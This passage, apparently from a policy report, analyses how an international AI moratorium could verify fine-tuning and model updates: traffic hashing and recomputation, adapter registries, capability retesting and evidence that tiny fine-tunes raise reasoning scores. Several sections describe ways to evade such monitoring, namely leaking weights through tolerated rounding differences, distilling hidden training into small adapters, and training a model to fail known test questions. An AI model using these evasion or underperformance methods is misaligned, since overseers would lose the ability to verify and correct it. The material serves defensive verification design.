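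2. The tap computes a hash of each small batch of traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data was. Only the hashes go to the verifier. A glass splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the operator the same signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else leaves.
3. The operator stores the traffic itself and keeps a manifest, which states what each stretch of traffic was.
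4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must send the matching traffic, the model's weights and the relevant settings to a sealed group of computers inside the data center.
5. Computers belonging to the operator, the verifier and a third party each confirm that the traffic matches the hash. They then run the request again on the declared model and compare the result with the recorded answer.
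6. The computers check that the model is on the list and that the work was inference. If they agree, only a short verdict leaves the sealed area.

Each side relies on its own computers because three decades of nuclear arms control research had produced only extremely simple chips that both sides could trust. An operator who cannot produce the traffic behind a hash fails the check, but a rerun that gives a different answer leads to an investigation, because the cause could be cheating or a technical fault.

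Honest reruns can also differ slightly because chips round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests share a batch. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya showed that reruns of work done on Nvidia chips can match exactly if the operator records these details and the exact weights, and the software avoids certain operations whose order varies. Checking a sample would take tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the cluster. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues instead measure how much honest runs vary and accept differences within that range. This tolerance might let through an adapter that barely changed the model, which an exact comparison would catch.

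The rule also needs proof that the weights answering customers are still the listed ones, which *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to provide without revealing them.

### What a random sample can catch

If a share p of the answers comes from unlisted models, the chance that n random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator who uses unlisted models for 1% of answers. If the operator uses them for only 0.1% of answers, the same chance requires 3,000 checks. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's design, gives a rule of thumb that after n clean checks, the verifier can be 95% sure that less than 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules, regardless of the cluster's size.

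A single customer's adapter may handle a very small share of the traffic, though. An unlisted adapter that answered one request in 10,000 would have about a 26% chance of appearing in a day's 3,000 checks, and a 95% chance within ten days. An operator who used it for only one day would probably escape detection.

Rerunning answers also cannot directly reveal a training job that used idle chips, because the job produces no answers to sample. But new weights are of little use until the operator serves them or takes them elsewhere. Answers from the new weights would not match a listed model, and a file of the weights sent out of the cluster would pass through the tap as traffic that no listed model could have produced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes its tap as a way to stop operators from taking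 out the results of hidden work, rather than from doing the work.

Tolerant comparisons weaken this protection, because an operator could hide data in the small differences they accept. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 fully used GPUs could leak up to 40 megabits per second this way, enough to move a 1-terabyte model in under three days. At that rate, a 0.4-gigabyte adapter would take less than 90 seconds. Exact reruns are therefore much more important when the verifier must guard against leaked adapters as well as whole models.

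The complete system is still a design. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that the firm is building on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimated that existing prototypes left about 1% of output open to misuse, and argued that recomputation alone would have to cut that share below 0.01% to make training impractical with current algorithms. Its author later concluded that recomputation was probably workable at short notice. But in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expected that determined states would be able to get around such monitors until research had advanced substantially.

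### Registering adapters

Cankaya does not discuss adapters, but a rerun needs the exact weights, including any adapter. If the verifier reran the insurer's prompts on the base model alone, the wording would soon differ from the original answers, which would then appear to come from an unlisted model. An adapter trained elsewhere and loaded for serving is therefore a new model for this purpose and needs its own entry on the list.

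Restricting serving hardware to approved, unchanging models closes the gap left by bans that cover only training. A provider that tuned a model on a small unmonitored machine would have to either register the adapter or serve customers from that same machine, which would limit how many customers it could reach.

Adapter files are small. A Llama-type model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers with seven large matrices each. A rank-16 adapter for a matrix with m rows and n columns has 16 × (m + n) weights.

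| Matrices in one layer | Size of each | Adapter weights in total |
|---|---|---|
| Two large attention matrices | 8,192 × 8,192 | 524,288 |
| Two small attention matrices | 8,192 × 1,024 | 294,912 |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 8,192 × 28,672 | 1,769,472 |
| Whole layer | | 2,588,672 |

Across eighty layers, an adapter has about 207 million weights, which take up 0.4 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Adapters for ten thousand customers would take up about 4 terabytes, a seventh of a 28-terabyte hard drive costing around €500. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a year of traffic records for 100,000 GPUs would take up to 1,260 petabytes, about 300,000 times as much. The drives for those records would cost some €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. The verifier's own register could store just a 32-byte hash of each adapter.

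Checking whether a model is on a list is clear-cut, but deciding whether it belongs there takes judgment, as Cankaya points out. If the verifier lists every adapter that a provider submits, inspectors will know which models ran, but the list will not restrict what the provider can run. If the verifier approves only some adapters, it needs grounds for refusing the others. The ban simplifies inspection of the serving cluster by moving the difficult decision to registration.

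### A separate facility for fine-tuning

A compromise would move customer training off the serving cluster. The insurer would send its letters to a monitored facility, where the provider would train the adapter. The verifier would check the job and add the adapter's hash to the list. The adapter would go to the serving cluster only after that, and the tap there would record its arrival.

The facility could be small. Forty H100s running at 30% of their rated speed could retrain adapters for all 10,000 customers every month, if each job were the size of the insurer's. Jobs as large as Baseten's clinical-notes example would need about 650 H100s.

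The verifier could also audit these jobs more easily than large training runs. Recomputation was designed mainly for inference, and *If you can't trust then verify* explains that auditing ordinary large-scale training could mean rerunning it on the whole cluster from the last saved checkpoint. But 16 H100s could repeat the insurer's entire LoRA job in about ten minutes, or 100 such jobs in about 16 hours. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides fine-tuning into smaller blocks. A customer can rerun each block separately inside a protected computing environment and compare the result with the provider's records.

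Rival governments would still need to trust the facility. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) propose a jointly verified data center for confidential computations. They think the data center and the necessary monitoring hardware could be ready within a few years with serious effort. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could issue receipts for their work, which might show that the model being served is one the verifier has already checked.

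Companies with closed models would also have to place their base weights in the facility. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Google let customers tune several Gemini models through its cloud service. A separate site would give thieves another place to steal such weights. It would also go against the advice of Scher and Thiergart, who want developers to keep weights in very few places because a verifier has to monitor every copy that runs. A company could avoid adding a site by walling off part of an existing data center for fine-tuning.

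### Delay, privacy and lost personalization

The insurer might not get its adapter by morning. Automated tests could be quick, since generating a million tokens of test answers would use about 1.4e17 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute for the LoRA job. But reviewing 10,000 adapters at an hour each would take one official more than five years of work. A week's delay would be acceptable for an adapter that teaches a new house style, but not for a fraud detector that needs retraining every day. A model that changes its weights while in use could not run at all, since each update would make it an unlisted model.

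The old claim letters also contain names, injuries and payments. The provider already sees this data, but giving an inspector access to it would be new. Supporters of the scheme can reply that the data stays in the sealed area and only a verdict comes out. Cankaya accepts that this area needs stricter protection than the serving halls, because the verifier's own programmable computers handle weights and customer data there, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. An insurer could reduce the risk by removing names before training. Reducing it would be harder for a hospital whose notes identify patients through the details of their cases.

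The rule would limit personalization most if providers trained an adapter for every user. A million adapters of the size calculated above would take up about 414 terabytes, which is manageable, but updating them daily would add nearly 12 entries to the list every second. Only automatic registration could keep up, which would leave no time for real scrutiny. The usual reply is that chat memory and similar methods already personalize a service, although learning stored outside the weights raises other questions. Users would still lose whatever an adapter can learn from their history that these methods cannot.

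### Whether safety fixes need approval

If customers discover a prompt that makes a listed model explain how to forge medical invoices, the provider could train the model to refuse, but that is also fine-tuning and produces new weights. Exempting safety fixes would restore the kind of allowance the ban removes. An operator could call any update a safety fix, and the verifier would have to examine the update to check whether it was one.

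Requiring the same approval for a fix would leave a known fault in service for longer. While waiting for approval, the provider could filter prompts, return to an earlier model on the list or withdraw the service. But Cankaya's sample list covers the software around a model as well as its weights, so even a new filter might need approval. A list of weights alone would let providers change filters immediately, but would give inspectors less control over what the model could do with its tools.

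The verifier could instead approve safety fixes provisionally. The provider would register the new weights, start serving them at once and keep the old version for comparison. The verifier would then complete its checks within a fixed number of days. MIRI's draft treats emergency changes to its compute limits similarly. During the provisional period, customers would be using a model that nobody had fully checked, but the verifier could still rerun its answers.

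## The view that capability tests should decide which updates are allowed

One way for a verifier to decide which updates to allow is to compare what the model can do before and after each one. The insurer's adapter would pass if teaching the model the house style had not made it better at hacking, weapons design or AI research. The verifier would not consider how much compute the job took or which chips it ran on.

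### Why compute is a poor guide

Suppose two customers fine-tune the same 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens each, one with claim letters and the other with worked examples of breaking into company networks. Each job takes 4.2e18 FLOP, so MIRI's draft would allow both without a report. The hospital group with 30 billion tokens of patient records would need permission from foreign inspectors, although its update is probably less dangerous than the one on network attacks.

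Compute has also become a weaker guide to the strength of whole models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed this in December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two proposals with limits of 1e27 FLOP would probably have allowed all of these models.

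Developers can also improve a model a great deal after pre-training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a newly pre-trained model predicts text. Lower is better, and later reinforcement learning does not affect it. The table shows the loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on a capability index, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

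| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These gains came from the developers' own reinforcement learning, so they do not show how much a job as small as the insurer's could add.

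### Gains from outside the base model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pre-training nor standard post-training, and they divide these gains by source. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, and the others work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization.

An inference gain comes from using more compute to answer a question. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using a method that combines many attempts at the same problem. A systems gain comes from what people add to a finished model, such as tools, elaborate prompts or fine-tuning for a narrow use. An asset gain comes from something the developer's testers did not have, such as classified data or specialized hardware.

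Any improvement from the insurer's adapter would count as a systems gain. Google's Big Sleep would also count. It gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a software flaw that the software's makers didn't know about. Adding tools like these doesn't change the weights, so neither a compute limit nor a ban on weight updates would necessarily prevent a similar gain, but a test of the whole system could detect it.

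Goemans and colleagues direct their criticism at developers who test a model once, before release, and then treat the result as settled. The developer cannot anticipate everything that customers will build. They recommend:

- testing for what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, instead of searching for its absolute limit
- sharing test methods with other developers, outside testers and national security agencies
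- watching leaderboards, research papers and code-sharing sites for new ways to strengthen models, and retesting deployed models when one appears
- forecasting how far a model's performance could rise above what current tests find.

They would also regulate some of the companies that build products on models. For example, they think the provider of a coding assistant far more capable than its base model should take some responsibility for testing. But they think most products built on frontier models do not advance what AI can do, and that requiring all the makers of these products to do frontier safety work may be neither feasible nor useful.

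Goemans and colleagues discuss continual learning as a future problem. A model that kept learning could become more useful and more personal, but a safe one could also become unsafe if malicious users fed it harmful data, or if it lost its safety training by accident while learning something else. They suggest monitoring after deployment and cite Berez, who argued in a 2026 post for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative that safety evaluations break when systems learn during deployment. A test result describes the weights that were tested, and a model that is still learning may have different weights by the next day.

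One objection is that the base model still limits what anyone can build on it. Big Sleep, for instance, needed a model at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the strongest systems still need the strongest models. They want to add to existing rules on models and do not propose a moratorium. But a moratorium would make their argument more important, because it would stop most improvement in base models and leave people looking for better ways to use the old ones.

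### What Anthropic's leaders propose

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In November 2026, Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

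Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. According to oaoage, the problems are that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, that developers can change the measured loss by changing their training or the test's format, and that a cap would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The first problem rules out loss as a limit on small updates, because pretraining loss describes the base model before any later training and stays the same whatever a customer adds.

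Anthropic would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A rule for updates could use all three. Measuring evasion separately would help catch an update that made a model better at hiding what it does but no better at anything else.

Anthropic's chief executive also opposes a pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Applying this rule would require measuring how much stronger the model was, regardless of whether the improvement came from a new pre-training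 run or an update to an old model.

The inside evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, so they could see a company's own updates as it made them. They could learn much less about what customers did with downloaded weights.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban some AI systems based on what they can do. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six of these characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one, including inside their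 own company.

The capabilities include automating or greatly accelerating AI research and hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

None of these traits depends on the amount of compute used. Fine-tuning would be illegal under this part of the bill only if the resulting system had one of the traits. The insurer's adapter would not add any of them, but a fine-tuning run of the same size that taught a model to help design a pathogen would produce a banned system.

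Learning after deployment is harder to classify. Read literally, "modify its own functions" could cover a model that updates its own weights as it runs, even if it only learns a user's vocabulary. A narrower reading would cover only a system that can redesign itself, not one whose operator runs a fixed learning program on it. Google's Titans design, whose memory module changes its own weights during use, would be a difficult case.

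*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that came out before the bill's text, also defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level or greater abilities across a broad range of tasks. If cheap fine-tuning would give a base model those abilities, the model would already meet the definition and could be illegal before anyone tuned it. Testers would have to try fine-tuning the model to find out whether it met the definition.

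Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 1e25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Thinking Machines' Inkling, at 1.1e25 FLOP, is above that threshold. The insurer could still tune it only if fine-tuning did not count as work on an advanced system.

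The list of traits would be a poor test for updates under a moratorium that keeps existing models in use. Reason points out that the sponsors have said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the strongest current models already have a banned trait, and the list cannot distinguish an update that adds nothing from one that adds a great deal, because that requires comparing the updated model with an earlier version.

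### How a retesting rule could work

The verifier would first test each model as it stood when the moratorium began, to set a baseline. The tests would cover the abilities the parties fear most, and the verifier would keep the exact weights, questions and settings along with the scores. Testers would also try to strengthen the model with tools and some fine-tuning, because customers will do the same.

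Testers must also grade answers the same way each time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one AI agent in commercial use, found that changes in who reviewed the agent's work hid a real improvement. If the verifier replaced its graders between tests, it could miss a gain or report one that had not occurred.

The rule would then need a permitted margin, since scores vary by chance. If a model gets about half of 400 questions right, the standard error of its score is

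√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 2.5 percentage points

The difference between the scores on two such tests has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the verifier could be reasonably sure of a change only if it was about 7 points or more. To detect a change of 2 points, it would need about 4,800 questions. Using the same questions both times would reduce that number, but it would also give providers more chance to learn them. A provider wants a score no higher than the last one, so if it knew the questions, it could train the model to get them wrong.

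The verifier should measure the margin from the original baseline. If it compared each version only with the one before, a model could gain a point a day, stay within a 2-point limit at every check, and end the month 30 points stronger.

Several events could trigger a new test:

- training on more than a set number of tokens, or on data about a sensitive subject
- new tools, or permission to act with less supervision
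- the discovery of a technique that strengthens models of the same type
- a fixed period since the last test.

The fixed period is meant to catch changes that nobody records. The performance of the agent in *Reliability of AI Agents* changed at times when its makers had recorded no new release. A law would also have to define how large a change must be to count. One American attempt is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026 that defines "material modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

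If a model exceeded the margin, the provider would have to return to the last version that passed. This is easy with a separate adapter, which the provider can unload without changing the base model. After merging an adapter into the base model, the provider needs a saved copy of the earlier weights. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a year of daily copies would fit on two 28-terabyte drives. But rollback cannot retrieve copies that someone has already taken, or undo what the model did while in service.

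### A model that changes every day

Suppose a provider's customer-service model learns from each day's conversations, and the automated tests consist of 10,000 tasks averaging 20,000 tokens. Running them on a 70-billion-parameter model takes

2 × 70 billion × 200 million = 2.8e19 FLOP

or ten times as much compute as the insurer's LoRA job. Sixteen H100s at 30% of their rated speed would need about 100 minutes. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than that, but the tests could still finish overnight.

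The provider could let a private copy of the model learn during the day, test it at night and put it into service in the morning if it passed. Customers would always be using a tested version, at most a day or two out of date. False alarms would be a nuisance, since an unchanged model would appear to exceed the limit about 2.5% of the time, or nine times a year, with a 7-point margin on the 400-question test. A second test with new questions would clear most false alarms.

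Expert testing is too slow for this schedule. If specialists took two weeks to examine a version, the provider would have released 14 more by the time they finished. The verifier could run automated tests every day and require the provider to pause its learning updates once a quarter for a full examination.

The daily tests should also cover more than the day's lessons. *Physical AI* (2026), which covers machines that learn by acting in the world, warns that tests of the most recently practiced task cannot show whether learning is cumulative. It recommends reporting gains and losses across a stated range of tasks and a stated period. For the customer-service model, that would mean repeating the hacking and biology tests even if the day's conversations were all about refunds.

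Overnight testing cannot work for a model that changes its weights during a single conversation. The verifier would instead have to test how the model learns, by giving copies of it many different experiences, including hostile ones, and measuring how much each copy changed from the baseline. Some users would still give the model experiences that the testers had not tried.

### Thousands of customer versions

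Giving the same tests to 10,000 customer adapters would take 2.8e23 FLOP. About 365 H100s could do this in a month, while training the adapters in the same time would take fewer than 40. About 250 harmless adapters would exceed the 7-point margin by chance, and each would need another test.

Random sampling would require fewer tests but would miss most of the adapters that exceed the margin. If 100 of the 10,000 adapters exceeded it, testing 300 chosen at random would find about three of them. Sampling works better against an operator who breaks the rules, since one proven violation is enough to act on. Here the adapters belong to different customers, and finding one that exceeds the margin doesn't identify the others.

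The verifier could instead examine some jobs more closely than others. Jobs involving claim letters or product descriptions would need only a quick automated check, while jobs that used reinforcement learning or trained on security, biology or AI research would get the full tests. This fits the view of Goemans and colleagues that most products do not advance the frontier. Someone would have to look at the customer's data, though, and a customer with bad intentions could disguise it.

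A better approach might be to test the allowance itself, by having testers try to make the most dangerous adapter they can under the limits that customers face, for example 10 million tokens at rank 16. If their best attempts stayed within the margin, the verifier could let every customer work under those limits without individual tests. Basing the compute limit on capability tests would justify it better than MIRI justifies its post-training cap. The main weakness is that a customer might have better data than the testers. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would.

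### Testing comes after training

MIRI prefers compute limits to capability tests because it thinks tests come too late. The same reason applies to updates, since somebody could steal a dangerous new version or use it in secret before the verifier has tested it.

Supporters of testing can reply that a small update starts from a model whose abilities the verifier has already measured. The provider can keep the new version isolated until it passes, and can pause training to test it. A job like the insurer's seems very unlikely to suddenly produce a model that can't be contained. This reply is much weaker for a run the size of Cursor's.

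Forecasts might also give some warning. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Goemans and colleagues consider forecasting promising for gains from extra compute at inference. They think gains from fine-tuning and other system improvements are harder to predict, and an update rule most needs to cover those gains.

A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. Success on a hacking task proves that the model can do it, but failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt or tools. The provider has little reason to look for better ones when a higher score would block the update. Outside testers should therefore run the tests, and a compute limit should still apply to larger runs. MIRI's draft already combines testing with a compute limit to some extent.

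### Updates that weaken safeguards

An update can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. Suppose the insurer's base model is able to explain how to forge medical invoices but refuses to do so. Fine-tuning on claim letters might weaken the refusals without teaching the model anything about forgery. A capability test could give the same score before and after, especially if the testers had worked around the refusals to measure the model's full ability.

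The verifier would therefore need a second baseline for behavior, measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests, including disguised ones, and how often it follows its operator's restrictions. The margin would limit how far those rates could fall. A provider whose adapter failed only this test could add safety training instead of abandoning the adapter. But the result would be another update, and the verifier would have to run both sets of tests again.

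## How much capability a small update can add

The insurer only wants better letters, but an exemption for training jobs of that size would also cover anything else done with the same amount of compute. In early 2025, about that much compute was enough to nearly double an ordinary language model's score on a mathematics competition. Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or brings out ones it already had.

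In an early survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) covered five kinds of inexpensive improvement: tools, prompting, software that lets a model work in several steps, choosing the best of several answers, and training on generated data. For each method, they estimated how much more pre-training compute would have produced the same benchmark gain. Most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

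These estimates relied on other researchers' published results. One percent of the training compute for a model like DeepSeek-V3 would be 3e22 FLOP, enough to need approval under MIRI's draft. Later experiments produced large gains with far less compute.

### Training on a thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and science, each with a long worked solution written by one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The examples came to 4.7 million tokens and the team made five passes over them, so the run took about

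6 × 32 billion × 23.5 million ≈ 4.5e18 FLOP

That is slightly more compute than full fine-tuning would take for the insurer's job. The approval threshold in MIRI's draft, 1e22 FLOP, is about 2,200 times larger, and the draft's post-training cap, 1e23 FLOP, is about 22,000 times larger.

| Test | Before | After training | With forced extra thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
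| MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

The last column involves no further training. When the model tries to finish thinking, the software adds the word "Wait" and makes it continue.

The AIME gain is large but amounts to only seven more problems solved. The science gain is about one and a half standard errors, so some of it could be chance.

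The choice of examples mattered more than their number. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examples picked at random from the same pool, it scored only 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours instead of 7, and the resulting model solved only one more problem than the one trained on the selected 1,000. Under a compute limit, the random and selected sets would count the same, while the full pool would count as 56 times larger.

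The worked solutions also transferred some of a stronger model's ability, a process called distillation. The teacher, a Gemini model, scored 60% on AIME 2024, and the fine-tuned model nearly matched it. The teacher generated about 212 million tokens to write solutions for the whole pool. If it had 100 billion active parameters, which is only a guess, this took 4.2e19 FLOP, or nine times the compute of the training run. Even if a rule counted this compute, the total would be about 200 times below the approval threshold. A moratorium that keeps strong models in service therefore keeps teachers available, and small updates could bring many weaker models closer to the frontier without advancing it.

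### When adapters match full fine-tuning

Muennighoff and colleagues trained every weight, but an adapter can often learn as much. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data, using adapters of rank 1 to 512. High-rank adapters improved as fast as full fine-tuning, and so did low-rank adapters until the data exceeded what they could store, after which they learned more slowly.

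Adapters also had to cover the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a model's weights. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse, even with as many trained weights. LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's when training used very large batches of examples.

Thinking Machines cite research in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and estimate that memorizing ordinary text takes around 1 bit per token. The rank-16 adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model has 207 million weights, so by this rough estimate it could memorize about 414 million tokens. Training on that much text once takes about 1.2e20 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of MIRI's approval threshold. Learning a general skill takes less storage than memorizing the text, so the adapter could learn from more text than this before running out of capacity.

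With much larger datasets, full fine-tuning has the advantage. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs in one setting and 20 billion tokens of raw text in another. Thinking Machines cite it as evidence that adapters fall behind when training resembles pre-training. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens would take 8.4e21 FLOP, which MIRI's draft allows without approval. An exemption limited to small adapters would therefore restrict how much new material a customer could teach a model, well before the compute limit did.

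Limiting adapter size would restrict reinforcement learning much less. Thinking Machines found that even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning when it used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems. It chose Llama over Qwen because Qwen's pre-training had included data that improves its mathematics, which would have made the effect of reinforcement learning harder to isolate.

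Their explanation is that each attempt ends in a single score, which provides at most one bit of information if it is only right or wrong, however long the attempt was. The experiment's 320,000 attempts therefore supplied at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million weights. The information from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would also fit in a low-rank adapter, and Thinking Machines predict that such an adapter could reproduce its results.

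The same reasoning applies at MIRI's threshold of 1e22 FLOP. With attempts of 1,000 tokens, reinforcement learning on an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model would reach that threshold after about 24 million attempts, or about 24 million bits at one bit per attempt. A rank-1 adapter for that model has 13 million weights, which can hold 26 million bits. The one-bit argument covers the usual policy-gradient methods, which make successful attempts more likely, but other algorithms might learn more from each attempt.

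### Thirteen trained weights

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small an adapter could be. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix W by

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe its strongest directions. The P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share.

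Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76% to 91% with 13 trained weights, and to 95% with 120. Those 13 weights take up 26 bytes, less than the 32-byte hash a verifier would keep to identify them. Training on worked solutions instead gave only 83% with 13 weights and 84% with 120.

The model made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000. If every attempt had reached the 4,096-token limit, the run would have taken about 1.7e19 FLOP, nearly 600 times less than 1e22 and nearly 6,000 times less than 1e23. Solutions to school problems are usually much shorter, and at 300 tokens each the total would be about 1.2e18 FLOP.

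Some of the gain depended on the prompt format. In a second experiment, which used a different format and trained on harder problems, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 weights raised that only to 91.8%. The model still improved clearly on harder tests. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 weights and 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and full fine-tuning scores from another team's study, so the comparison is approximate.

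Thirteen numbers are too few to store a course in mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and mainly learned a style, such as writing longer solutions. Whatever the explanation, an exemption for updates with few trained weights or small files would not limit gains of this kind.

*LoRA Without Regret* and TinyLoRA both used reinforcement learning, but a small adapter can also be trained to imitate another model that has already been through it. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes adapters with less than 0.5% as many weights as the base model. After training on 100 problems to imitate such a model, the adapted models matched its accuracy on two mathematics tests. An operator could therefore do the compute-heavy reinforcement learning on hidden hardware, then copy the result in a job small enough to fall within almost any exemption.

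### Whether the ability was already there

If small updates only bring out what a model can already do, a verifier could in principle find the limit of what they could achieve by testing the original model hard enough. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate for that problem is

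pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail in one attempt but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500.

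| Training steps | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 training steps, the model was almost three times as likely as the original to solve a new problem on the first attempt. But with 256 attempts per problem, it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than the original did. The training run used 460,800 attempts, or about 2.8e19 FLOP at an average of 1,000 tokens per attempt.

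The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems that included images. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems within 1,024 attempts and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The team checked for lucky guesses by reading the working on the hardest solved problems, and most of those problems had at least one valid solution. They concluded that reinforcement learning made good answers more likely without adding new ways of reasoning. A model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, however, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

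Later results are consistent with this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterward. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. For factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that trained models had a clear lead with up to 64 attempts, but the lead shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's score with one attempt by 2.1 points, but its score with 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

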